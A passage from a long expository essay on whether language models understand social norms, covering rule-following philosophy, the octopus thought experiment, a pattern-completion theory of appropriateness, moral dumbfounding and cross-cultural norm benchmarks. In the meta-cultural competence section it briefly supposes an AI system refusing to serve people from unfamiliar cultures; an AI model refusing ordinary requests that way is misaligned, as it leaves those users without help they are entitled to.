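Lazar describes a related experiment in which he and his colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, with each version giving more reason to choose it than the last. When asked directly, the models agreed with this order about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then made them choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose a version more often as the reason for it grows stronger. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent on coherence, while a model without assistant training scored 10 per cent. So models can rank reasons correctly when asked to and still fail to follow that ranking when they choose. The statements were rather arbitrary, though, and models might do better in a similar experiment with familiar norms.

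None of these experiments would show for certain what happens inside a model. But a model that imitated understanding well enough to apply new reasons to new cases, ignore irrelevant changes and keep to its own justifications would be doing most of what people mean by understanding a reason. That would greatly weaken the argument from evidence.

### Following a rule

The argument from participation usually starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil answers correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. His earlier answers fit the teacher's rule, but they also fit a rule of adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. The teacher can explain the rule more fully, but the pupil could misread the explanation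 too.

Etiquette raises the same difficulty. A foreign student in Chengdu learns never to unwrap a gift while the guest is present. When a friend brings flowers, the student follows the rule literally and leaves them wrapped all evening, and they wilt. Adding an exception for flowers would not cover other gifts that need immediate attention, such as a live crab.

Wittgenstein concludes that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it further, and that they show this grasp in how they act from case to case. Following a rule is a practice, which people learn through training and correction. This seems to count against a system that has only read descriptions of a practice. But Wittgenstein's point also applies to people, since no finite number of correct answers from a human pupil rules out a deviation at the next step.

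The implications of Wittgenstein's work for language models depend on how one reads him. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke reads Wittgenstein as arguing that no fact about an individual makes it true that she follows one rule rather than another. A community accepts her as following the rule when her answers agree with theirs often enough. On that reading, a model whose answers agreed with a group's often enough would meet the only standard that people meet.

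Charles Taylor rejects this reading in his essay *To Follow a Rule* (1993). He thinks people's agreement depends on a shared background understanding, most of it unspoken and much of it bodily. A person shows deference to an elder by how far away she stands and when she falls silent, without having any rule in mind. People also act together, as when two people using a two-handed saw have to find a common rhythm. Taylor draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who pointed out that the formula "a gift calls for a gift in return" leaves out the timing. Someone who reciprocates at once seems to want to be rid of the debt, and someone who waits too long seems to have forgotten it.

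The argument from participation depends on Taylor's reading, which is harder to test. A model can give sensible advice about when to return a gift. Taylor could answer that the model has a good map, which is different from knowing one's way around. But if having the map and knowing one's way around never led to different behaviour, he would only be reserving the word "understanding" for participants.

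### What Collins thinks one has to take part in

The sociologist Harry Collins ties the argument more closely to things that can be observed. In an interview with BCS, the British professional body for computing, he says that human intelligence is located in human society, whereas builders of AI try to reproduce the brain. He illustrates the difference in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) with cycling. An engineer could build a machine that balances on a bicycle, but riding in traffic also depends on local understandings about eye contact and who gives way, which differ from city to city and keep changing. Collins holds that people can acquire such knowledge only by becoming part of the society that has it, a process called socialisation.

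In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) grants that language models have become startlingly good with language and may be able to keep up with changing knowledge by learning from the internet. But he thinks they have "no moral compass", because they produce fabrications as fluently as facts.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how models gather data with how scientists build knowledge. One of its examples comes from a 2014 study in which physicists explained how they had chosen to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. Scientists seldom publish their reasons for ignoring something, so a model's training data could include the fringe paper but not the conversations in which people dismissed it. The reasons behind many implicit norms also go unrecorded. For example, a family may stop inviting a cousin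 because of how he behaves at dinner, and nobody writes down why.

Collins has made a concession that narrows his own argument. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), he and Robert Evans argue that a person can learn to talk fluently about a practice without taking part in it, which they call interactional expertise. Collins, for example, spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without doing physics. In a 2006 test, he and a physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine researchers compared their answers. Seven couldn't tell who was the physicist, and two thought it was Collins.

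Collins doesn't think one needs to build detectors to understand talk about them, and by the same logic a system might learn a norm about gifts without receiving a gift. But he still requires long immersion in conversation with the people concerned. He thinks reading alone is not enough, because so much of what a group knows is shared only in speech. Whether training on billions of written conversations comes close to such immersion is partly a factual question.

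His position does predict a difference in behaviour. Models should do worst on norms that are recent, local and mostly spoken, even when members of the group agree about them. To test this, members could put their own questions to a fellow member, an outsider who had lived among them, an outsider who had only read about them, and a model, then judge the answers without knowing who wrote them. If Collins is right, the model should do about as well as the outsider who had only read about the group. If it did as well as the outsider who had lived there, anyone who still denied that it understood would be relying on their definition of understanding.

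### The octopus and the new arrivals

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyperintelligent octopus that knows nothing of life on land taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it has never come across bears or sticks.

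Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, and conclude that a system trained only on the form of words can't learn it. In their thought experiment, an octopus learns to imitate two people by overhearing their messages, but can't help when one of them asks how to fend off a bear. This failure was meant to reveal that the octopus hadn't learned meaning. When Bender and Koller tried the question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, its replies were useless. Current assistants handle such questions easily because people have written a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people. Bender and Koller could still say that a model doesn't know what a bear is, but that claim would now rest on their definition of meaning, since the models no longer fail to help.

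Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, change the story so that culture causes the difficulty. Two pairs of friends now share the cable, each with its own history and style, and the octopus learns to imitate both. A third pair is then shipwrecked, and one of the newcomers asks to speak to her friend on the other island. The octopus has no record of how these two talk. It could deny that the friend is there, like an AI system that refuses to serve people from unfamiliar cultures. It could carry on in a style it knows and puzzle the newcomer, much as models make more things up about cultures that are rare in their training data. It could also go back to listening at fixed intervals, which Saha and colleagues compare to current work that fine-tunes models on more balanced cultural data, but new people won't arrive on schedule.

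They prefer an octopus that notices that the pattern is new, keeps the conversation going and learns quickly from it. They call this ability in AI systems meta-cultural competence, and divide it into two parts. Variational awareness means having a reasonable estimate of how much a practice varies between groups. Explication and negotiation means telling users what information the system lacks about their culture, and getting it with as few questions as possible. Suppose a user writes that her new neighbours, from a community that barely appears in the model's training data, have just handed her a parcel. A meta-culturally competent assistant would explain that customs differ, rather than assume that the American or the Chinese one applies, and might suggest asking the neighbours whether to open the parcel now.

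Saha and colleagues propose a way to measure variational awareness. If a model gives each possible answer d a probability p(d), its uncertainty is the entropy H = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d). About two-thirds of countries drive on the right and one-third on the left, so the entropy for the question "Which side do people drive on?" should be about 0.92. If the question names a country, the entropy should be zero, since no country allows both. The researchers count how often naming a country lowers the model's entropy, as it should.

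The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with 25 questions about everyday customs and facts in five countries. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty for only 24 per cent of the questions about Iran, 40 per cent for China and Kenya, and 48 per cent for India and the United States. Accuracy followed a different pattern, and was lowest for the United States, at 36 per cent, and highest for Kenya, at 48 per cent. The researchers present this as a demonstration, and a much larger model might do far better.

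Saha and colleagues say their preferred octopus could serve every newcomer while remaining oblivious to what culture is, and they don't claim it would understand life on land. People on either side of the dispute about understanding could therefore accept meta-cultural competence as a practical goal. Their measure also leaves out the reasons behind norms. A model could learn exactly how an arbitrary norm varies, such as which side of the road people drive on, without learning why anyone minds when a guest opens a present too soon.

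## The case that people also follow norms by completing patterns

A group of researchers centred on Google DeepMind propose that people, too, act mostly by predicting what comes next. Each person in effect asks what someone like her would do in circumstances like these, and acts on the most likely answer. Leibo and colleagues presented this theory of appropriateness in December 2024, and Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) reworked it in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. Sceptics say that language models may only reproduce patterns, whereas people know what their norms are about, and the group doubt this claim about people. Julia Haas, who led the roadmap that separates moral performance from moral competence, also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so researchers can evidently take both ideas seriously.

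### From a pattern to an action

Leibo and colleagues model a person as an actor playing the role of herself. The actor predicts what she would do, and that prediction becomes her action. In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table in front of her:

1. The scene enters her global workspace, a term from neuroscience for what is active in a person's mind at the moment. The model represents it as text.
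2. Her memory adds whatever is relevant, in this case that she is hungry and likes apples.
3. The model turns all this into a prompt that ends by asking what Alice does next.
4. A network p, which works like a language model, gives each possible action a a probability p(a | z), where z is the content of the workspace. "Alice eats the apple" is likely, so she probably eats it.
5. The whole episode goes into her memory, where it can affect later choices.

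If Alice remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect and come to mind in many more situations. But if there is a plate on the table instead of a banana, she doesn't need a reminder that plates are inedible, because the network has already learned that.

In the model, Alice can also ask herself questions before she acts. If she asks how long it is until her next meal and the answer is an hour, she may eat nothing. In social situations, she asks what kind of situation she is in, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in that situation. Leibo and colleagues don't claim that people literally talk to themselves this way.

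Some situations take more of this work than others. The 2024 paper uses an example from the philosopher Peter Railton, in which an airline strands a traveller, Martha, overnight in Dallas. She phones an old college friend there without hesitation. In Tokyo she would hesitate to phone a former exchange student she knew just as well, because she wouldn't know whether an unexpected call was polite.

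### Norms without built-in rewards

Bicchieri's account of social norms includes a preference for conforming, and her games assign a payoff to each outcome. Leibo and colleagues object that in such theories the researcher has to supply the preferences or payoffs from outside, and that small changes to them can reverse the result. Their own model uses neither, and treats a sanction as information that changes which action is more probable. For example, a host may be more likely to open a present at once than to wait. She then hears her aunt mock a neighbour for tearing off the paper in front of a guest. If this makes her more likely to wait than to open the present at once, the remark worked as a sanction, even though it wasn't aimed at her and the neighbour never heard it.

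Newcomers should therefore be able to learn norms by watching how people react to others, if they can tell which reactions express disapproval. Leibo and colleagues recount how the anthropologist Jean Briggs, living with Inuit hosts in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to express their disapproval increasingly strongly.

Goals work the same way in the model. If a manager's workspace contains the goal of maximising quarterly profits, the network will produce actions that people associate with profit. Tastes come from experience. For example, someone with many memories of happily listening to Mongolian folk music concludes that she is the kind of person who likes it.

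The researchers accept that incentives affect people, but argue that pattern completion explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions. That last claim is doubtful, because the network has already learned a whole culture, including what its members want, so the preferences are still there but harder to see. The theory also rules out very little, since it can imitate any reward-based explanation by adding a goal to the text. The 2024 paper concedes that the theory does not immediately suggest a role for dopamine, a brain chemical that many neuroscientists associate with reward.

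### Implicit norms in memory, explicit norms in context

A language model can follow an instruction because it is in the prompt, or behave in some way because training has changed its network. Leibo and colleagues think the norms people follow divide in a similar way. Explicit norms guide people only when they call them to mind, whereas implicit norms have become part of the brain's network through repetition. Someone new to a card game has to keep the rules in mind to play properly, but after enough games she can follow them without thinking about them.

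When the two kinds of norm conflict, the researchers expect people usually to follow the implicit one, at least in private. People can talk themselves out of an obligation to give to charity, but seldom out of a deeply absorbed implicit norm. "Repetition changes implicit norms, not reflection," they write, and sound arguments are no better than unsound ones at changing them.

They want the theory to explain five features of norms:

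- **Context-dependence.** The workspace contains the setting and the person's role, so a change in either can change what she does.
- **Arbitrariness.** The network reproduces precedent whatever its content. If one could replace a fraction f of a host's memories of people leaving presents wrapped with memories of people opening them, she would become more likely to open hers as f increased. Arbitrary norms can still matter enormously. Religious dissenters once accepted persecution rather than change the number of fingers with which they crossed themselves.
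- **Automaticity.** A familiar norm needs only a short completion, so people can follow it while distracted.
- **Change.** Each new precedent makes the next more likely. In an experiment that the researchers cite, a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority exceeded about 25 per cent.
- **Sanctioning.** The researchers' definition of a norm already includes it.

The last of these is true by definition, so the theory doesn't really explain it. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that rival theories can explain much of the rest. They also cite studies in which language models predicted activity in the brain's language areas. These studies support the idea that people predict words as they listen, but choosing how to behave at dinner could still work differently.

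### Reasons given after the fact

Suppose a host puts a present aside unopened, and when a foreign guest asks why, she says that opening it would look greedy. Did that reason lead her to put it aside? Leibo and colleagues describe such an episode as a sequence (x, y, z), where x is what was in her mental workspace beforehand, y is the act, and z is what she says later. Rationalist theories of judgment hold that x already contains reasons that justify y, while intuitionist theories hold that the justification may first appear in z.

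Split-brain patients are the clearest case of people making up reasons for their actions. Surgeons have disconnected the two halves of their brains to treat epilepsy. Researchers can give the right half a reason to do something, and the patient's left hand starts doing it. When the researchers ask why, the patient confidently makes up a reason, because the left half, which controls speech, has no access to the real one.

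People with intact brains may also do things well without knowing the purpose. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza, who get most of their meat by hunting with bows. The makers didn't know some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

Haidt (2001) makes the best-known argument that moral reasons usually follow judgments, in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. In his example, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong, then look for reasons, such as inbreeding or emotional damage, although the story excludes both. Eventually many say something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong," a reaction psychologists call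 moral dumbfounding.

Haidt compares people in this position to lawyers building a case, not judges looking for the truth. In his model, a quick intuition produces the judgment, and reasoning then serves mainly to persuade others. He thinks people sometimes reason their way to a judgment on their own, but rarely, and mainly when the intuition is weak. He presents the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

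In a later experiment quoted in the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund gave half the participants a distracting task. More of these participants became dumbfounded, but their judgments didn't change. Leibo and colleagues would expect this if the verdict comes from an implicit norm and giving reasons requires a longer chain of thought.

Reasons that come too late to cause one judgment can still influence later ones. Leibo and colleagues adopt Haidt's idea that a good justification spreads as people repeat it, until it shapes how they judge similar cases. A girl who has often heard her mother tell guests that tearing the wrapping off a gift looks greedy may come to see it as greedy herself.

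### How common is dumbfounding?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people had reasons but the interviewer had dismissed them. They repeated the interview with students, and many withdrew their reasons and said they were dumbfounded, as in Haidt's account. Yet none of the 21 who disapproved believed that the act would have no bad consequences. When asked why they had withdrawn their reasons, most said they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to assume that nobody was harmed.

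In another study, 36 of 53 students (68 per cent) said that what Julie and Mark did was not OK. Only 14 of the 53 both accepted that it was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of those 14 had objected, compared with 32 of the other 39. After interviewing the four, the researchers counted only one as truly dumbfounded.

The students' verdicts matched their reasons, but that doesn't show which came first. They gave their verdicts four weeks before the researchers asked what they believed about harm. Haidt had already raised this problem about studies of abortion. A gut feeling that abortion is wrong could lead people to believe that life begins at conception, rather than the reverse.

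Later work found that dumbfounding is real but less common than Haidt's account suggested. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that for almost two decades the evidence for it came from one unpublished study of 30 people. It also reports that half of the people Royzman and colleagues excluded for having reasons were excluded by mistake. With better criteria, some people still maintained a judgment without a reason.

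It is also unclear how far these findings apply to everyday norms. According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*, most evidence that people reason towards a conclusion they favour concerns judgments about themselves, although moral judgments can bias later reasoning too. Incest is also an unusual subject. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people lack reasons for taboos because they learn them with little discussion, and that they learn more about the reasons for norms that others debate. If so, the same person may know why hosts leave presents wrapped, which people explain to foreigners, but not why she stands at a particular distance from a colleague.

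### A difference of degree

Models do something similar to justifying a choice after making it. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models more than 600 trolley problems, dilemmas about whether to sacrifice some people to save others. The models, which are now old, tended to appeal to duties in their reasoning before the verdict, but their explanations afterwards shifted towards consequences. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral explanations of 13 models by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Nearly all the models argued mostly from the abstract principles of the highest stages, whereas most adults appeal to law and social order. Some models gave these justifications for choices typical of lower stages. But all of them were far more consistent from one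 dilemma to the next than people are, which is a reason not to compare them too closely with people.

If people often act first and find reasons later, a model isn't unusual in giving reasons that didn't produce its judgments. The difference between completing patterns and understanding is then a matter of degree, and it can vary from norm to norm. This weakens the objection that a model can't understand a norm because it only predicts text.

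This case doesn't refute the sceptics, however. Leibo and colleagues assume that a model trained on enough of a culture's text can stand in for an adult member of that culture, which the argument from participation denies. The 2024 paper also presents its model as something to be judged by its usefulness, not as a description of how people "really are". Even if it is useful to model people as language models, that alone doesn't show that the two work alike.

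### Cases without a precedent

People also use reasons to judge cases that are new to them, such as the gift of an ice-cream cake. When they judge whether someone may jump a queue, they consider what queues are for. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, even Haidt's original experiment included a dilemma that the researchers expected people to reason through: whether to steal to save a loved one's life.

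Leibo and colleagues can answer that reasoning is itself a longer form of pattern completion. In their example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The quick completion is that the ball costs 10 cents. Someone who has learned to write out the equations gets the right answer, 5 cents. The host could likewise work through the custom's purpose, step by step, before she opens the box.

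This is a reasonable answer, but it removes much of the original contrast. If completing a pattern can include working out what a norm's purpose implies, then calling something pattern completion leaves open whether it uses reasons. Finding out requires testing whether a different reason would have led to a different verdict, which researchers can do with both people and models. A long chain of thought is not enough evidence, since people who are good with numbers sometimes use that skill to explain away statistics that contradict their politics.

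### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations about what models will do. Their defenders haven't spelled out all of these, so some entries in the table are inferences. Those in the last column assume that models resemble people in the way Leibo and colleagues suggest.

| Point | Text is enough | Correct answers don't show understanding | People complete patterns too |
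|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between societies | Models know a society's norms about as well as people have described them in writing | Models repeat stereotypes and do worst on local norms that people mostly pass on in speech | Models resemble a traveller from the culture that dominates their training text |
| Exceptions | Models can use a norm's reason to recognise exceptions nobody has written about | Models know published exceptions but miss new ones | Models and people both recognise familiar exceptions quickly and need longer reasoning for new ones |
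| Meaning | Models explain a practice much as its members do | Models repeat guidebook explanations and miss what members leave unsaid | Members often explain their practices after the fact, so they also differ among themselves |
| Unprompted conduct | Models have the knowledge to follow a norm unasked, but may lack the inclination | Models pass a quiz on a norm but overlook it when nothing in the prompt points to it | Models follow habits that training has repeated, but need reminders of rules they have seldom met |
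| New norms | A good written description is enough | Models need long immersion in the group's conversations, if Collins is right | Models can learn from a group's reactions, if they recognise them as sanctions |
| Teaching reasons | Reasons help models judge new cases correctly | Models may learn to recite the reasons without using them | A reason in the prompt can change a verdict at once, but lasting change depends on repetition more than on how good the reason is |

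## Whether models know how norms differ between societies

Almost everywhere, people think it is worse to laugh at a funeral than at a party. According to Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), which announced the results of a survey in 90 societies, everyday norms are much more similar than different. This makes it easy to overrate a model, because one that gave the American answer for every country would probably still be roughly right about most behaviour in Vietnam and Rwanda. To find out whether a model has learned anything specific to Vietnam or Rwanda, researchers have to look at how its answers for the two differ.

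### Ninety societies, 150 scenarios

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) describes the survey, which combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, eating, flirting and reading a newspaper, with ten situations, such as a funeral, a job interview and a bus. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people each rated some of the 150 scenarios on a six-point scale, which the researchers recoded to run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

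Eriksson and colleagues gave GPT-5 the name of a society and a scenario, and asked for the average rating people there would give. They repeated the question five times for each combination. Based on the answers, they hypothesized that models understate the differences between societies and that they do better on behaviour people consider vulgar. They publicly registered both hypotheses before testing three later models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

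The researchers measured separately how large the models thought the differences were and whether they assigned them to the right societies. Suppose people in three societies rate singing on a bus, and two models estimate the averages:

| Society | Survey | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 |

The size measure divides the spread (standard deviation) of a model's estimates by the spread of the survey averages. The pattern measure is the correlation between the estimates and the averages, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. Model X puts the societies in the right order but makes them too similar, so it scores 0.4 on size and 1 on pattern. Model Y matches the survey's spread, so it scores 1 on size, but it scores −0.5 on pattern because it rates the wrong societies as strict.

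The real models did poorly on both measures, although they did well when the researchers compared scenarios within a single society:

| Model | Size of differences | Pattern of differences | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models can therefore identify which behaviour suits which situation, as the group's American study also found, but they are much worse at estimating how societies differ. With a correlation of 0.27, the estimates account for only about 7 per cent of the variation between societies. Chance error in the survey explains little of this weak correlation. The typical average came from 54 ratings, and correcting for the resulting noise raised the pattern scores only to between 0.26 and 0.40, and the size scores to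 between 0.47 and 0.54.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) had already found something similar for broad cultural values. The models' answers for all countries lay close together, near the middle of almost every scale.

### Why the models make societies look alike

Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack knowledge of particular societies, fail to retrieve it, or are bad at turning it into numbers. They can rule out a general tendency to avoid extreme answers, because within a society the models' ratings of the scenarios were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people's.

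A lack of knowledge would be enough to explain the small differences. A forecaster who has no idea whether Rwandans or Poles are stricter about singing on buses should give both the global average. More generally, if her estimates have a correlation of r with the truth, she minimises her squared error by making their spread r times the true spread. The models' correlations were around 0.3, so their estimates should have had about 30 per cent of the real spread, but they had 43 to 49 per cent. This is a rough calculation from averages over many scenarios, but it suggests that the models' estimates varied, if anything, too much between societies for how accurate they were. Telling the models to exaggerate the differences would probably make their estimates worse.

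Reasoning may help a little. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which generated some hidden reasoning before each answer, had the two highest pattern scores. But the models differ in many other ways, and the researchers warn against using the results to rank them.

### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's pattern score averaged 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models' scores put the behaviours in much the same order.

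The survey also asked whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly see it as vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking sense. The more often participants chose "vulgar", the better the models identified which societies were stricter, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 15 behaviours. The relationship also held across the 150 scenarios after the researchers allowed for societies differing more about some scenarios than others. They found no such advantage for behaviour that people called inconsiderate.

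Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. Travel guides warn couples about kissing in public, but few authors discuss where people mind someone reading a newspaper at a restaurant table. If this guess is right, it supports the view that models learn norms from text, as long as the text exists. Collins would also predict this, since he expects models to do worst on what people share only in speech. The two sides would still disagree about whether more text could close the gap.

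Another explanation is that a model can get kissing right by relying on a stereotype that happens to be accurate. According to *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, societies that give more weight to purity, loyalty and authority are stricter about vulgar behaviour in particular. A rough idea of how conservative each society is would therefore be enough to rank them fairly well on kissing, but it would help much less with newspapers.

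One way to tell the difference is to compare societies with similar reputations. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a good pair because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. If a model's estimates reflected how the two countries differ, they would differ by about one point where the survey averages differed by one point. They differed by between −0.02 and 0.10 points when the researchers asked in English, and between −0.19 and 0.06 when they asked in Arabic. The estimates in effect did not reflect how Algerian norms differ from Saudi ones. This is only weak support for the stereotype explanation, because it comes from a single pair tested on at most 30 scenarios. The evidence on vulgarity is also limited, because the survey included only 15 behaviours.

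### The default culture

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also near the top.

This fits the idea that a model behaves like a traveller from the culture that dominates its training text. But the default answers reflect the models' own picture of America, which differs somewhat from the survey results. They weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in closeness.

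All four models were also stricter than people, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. This may be because people write about everyday behaviour mainly when somebody minds it, or because developers train assistants to be cautious.

The estimates tended to have smaller errors for societies that scored higher on the United Nations' Human Development Index, with correlations between score and error of −0.52 to −0.77. However, these societies also tended to have more typical norms and sharper contrasts between scenarios, which were both associated with smaller errors. Once the researchers took this into account, most of the relationship disappeared, and in some models all of it.

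The models' estimates captured the distinctive norms of Western societies no better than those of Asian societies. When an Asian society's rating differed from the global average by one point, the models' estimates moved in the same direction by 0.26 to 0.44 points on average. For Western societies, the figure was 0.18 to 0.29 points. The two ranges come from different numbers of societies and have wide margins of error, but they don't support the idea that models understand Western norms in more detail than those of other societies.

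### Asking in the local language

A model may have learned Turkish norms mostly from Turkish text and may not use them when asked in English. The researchers therefore repeated 30 of the scenarios for 16 societies, in the languages in which each society was surveyed. The pattern scores rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points. The differences between societies in the models' answers also grew, which closed between 22 and 69 per cent of the gap in size.

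Some of that extra difference may have come from the languages themselves. If a model tends to give higher numbers in German than in Turkish, whatever the country, its estimates for Germany and Turkey will move apart for reasons unrelated to norms. To check, the researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Using each country's own language brought the estimated differences closer to the real ones in two of the four models.

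The models were even worse at estimating how norms had changed. An earlier survey had covered 26 of the societies and 120 of the scenarios between 2000 and 2003, so the researchers also asked the models to estimate the norms of twenty years ago. Guessing that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right for about 56 per cent of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction right for 65 per cent, and the other three for only 46 to 52 per cent. Some of their limited success in estimating how much norms had changed came from predicting that headphones had become normal.

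### The people in the survey

The survey's main weakness is its samples. Local researchers recruited volunteers by email, social media and other means, and on average 70 per cent of a society's sample were students. A model that knew what most Rwandans think could score badly if the Rwandans in the survey thought differently.

Eriksson and colleagues made two checks. In the 54 societies with enough students, the students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the whole sample. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general, its pattern score rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. These checks don't entirely settle the matter, because the non-students also came from convenience samples. But the survey's results on belief in God, gender equality and issues such as divorce correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those of larger values surveys that used nationally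 representative samples. The samples therefore reflect real differences between societies, though perhaps less faithfully for everyday behavior such as reading a newspaper on a bus than for religion.

### Judging etiquette in 75 countries

A rating on a scale is a demanding test, because a model can know that something is rude without knowing how rude. *NormAd*, the set of etiquette stories by Rao and colleagues, requires only a verdict on whether behavior is acceptable. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to turn norms from the Cultural Atlas into short stories. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. In Egypt this is a mistake, because guests should leave a little food as a sign of abundance.

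The model answers "yes", "no" or "neither". Along with the story, the prompt contains either the rule about leaving food, the country together with a value (appreciation for the host's effort), or only the word "Egypt".

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 got 87.6 per cent right when given the rule, though it may have had an advantage because it had helped to create the stories. The best models scored 59 to 63 per cent when given a value and a country, and 51 to 56 per cent when given only the country. They did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones, and their scores were lowest on gifts. In a small comparison, students from India, China and South Korea got 91.6 per cent right about their own countries when they were also given the value. Rao and colleagues concluded that models struggle to adapt to cultural context.

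### A question that nobody could answer

In a November 2026 audit, *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues found that part of this apparent failure comes from the test. The corrected version of *NormAd* has 2,615 stories. The right answer is "yes" for 943 of them, "no" for 875 and "neither" for 797. Rao and colleagues created the "neither" stories by pairing each one with a rule from a different part of the world, so that the rule would have nothing to do with the story.

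In one such story, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving. The rule says to dress neatly and avoid old clothes. A model that is given the rule can answer "neither", because the rule is irrelevant to the story. In the hardest version, the model is given only the story and the word "Peru". Nothing there indicates that the rule is about clothes, and most people would reasonably answer that thanking one's host is acceptable, but *NormAd* counts that answer as a mistake.

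Singh and colleagues therefore asked seven models separately whether a norm applies to a case (applicability) and whether the act follows it (conformity). They scored conformity only on the stories where a norm applies. They measured both with Youden's J. For conformity, J is the share of acceptable acts that the model accepts, plus the share of violations that it rejects, minus 1. A model that accepts 90 per cent of acceptable acts and rejects 70 per cent of violations scores 0.6. One that accepts everything scores 0, the same as guessing. J works the same way for applicability, with relevant and irrelevant norms in place of acceptable acts and violations.

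In the table, each cell gives applicability first and conformity second:

| Model | With the rule | With a value and the country | With the country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 / 0.97 | 0.51 / 0.94 | 0.15 / 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.81 / 0.96 | 0.38 / 0.72 | 0.11 / 0.57 |
| Five small open models (average) | 0.56 / 0.84 | 0.15 / 0.62 | 0.01 / 0.46 |
| All seven (average) | 0.63 / 0.88 | 0.24 / 0.68 | 0.05 / 0.53 |

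When the prompt names only a country, models' accuracy at judging whether a norm applies falls almost to chance. This is unavoidable because the prompt leaves out the rule, so the result doesn't show that models can't tell when a norm is relevant. Their accuracy at judging whether behavior conforms to a norm is more informative, and it falls much less.

The flaw also makes the best model look worse than it is. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 65.3 per cent right on the original three-way question when given only a country, a modest improvement on 2024, but a model that gets every "neither" story wrong can score at most 69.5 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly accepted 96 per cent of the acceptable acts and rejected 91 per cent of the violations. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 97 per cent of the acceptable acts but rejected only 62 per cent of the violations, so it would often tell a traveller that a faux pas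 was fine. Gifts were the hardest subject for the models, whether or not they were given the rule. One model accepted all 22 violations of Latin American gift etiquette, and another accepted only one.

### Frontier and small models

The small models in the audit also seemed to confuse "this rule doesn't apply" with "this act is wrong", while the two that the researchers class as frontier models, meaning among the most capable, did not. For example, a rule to pass objects with the right hand is equally relevant whether Alice passes a plate with her right hand or her left, so a model should be equally likely to say that the rule applies in both cases. When the frontier models had the rule, their rates of answering "does not apply" differed by less than one percentage point between violations and acceptable acts. In the small models, the rate was 38 points higher for violations on average.

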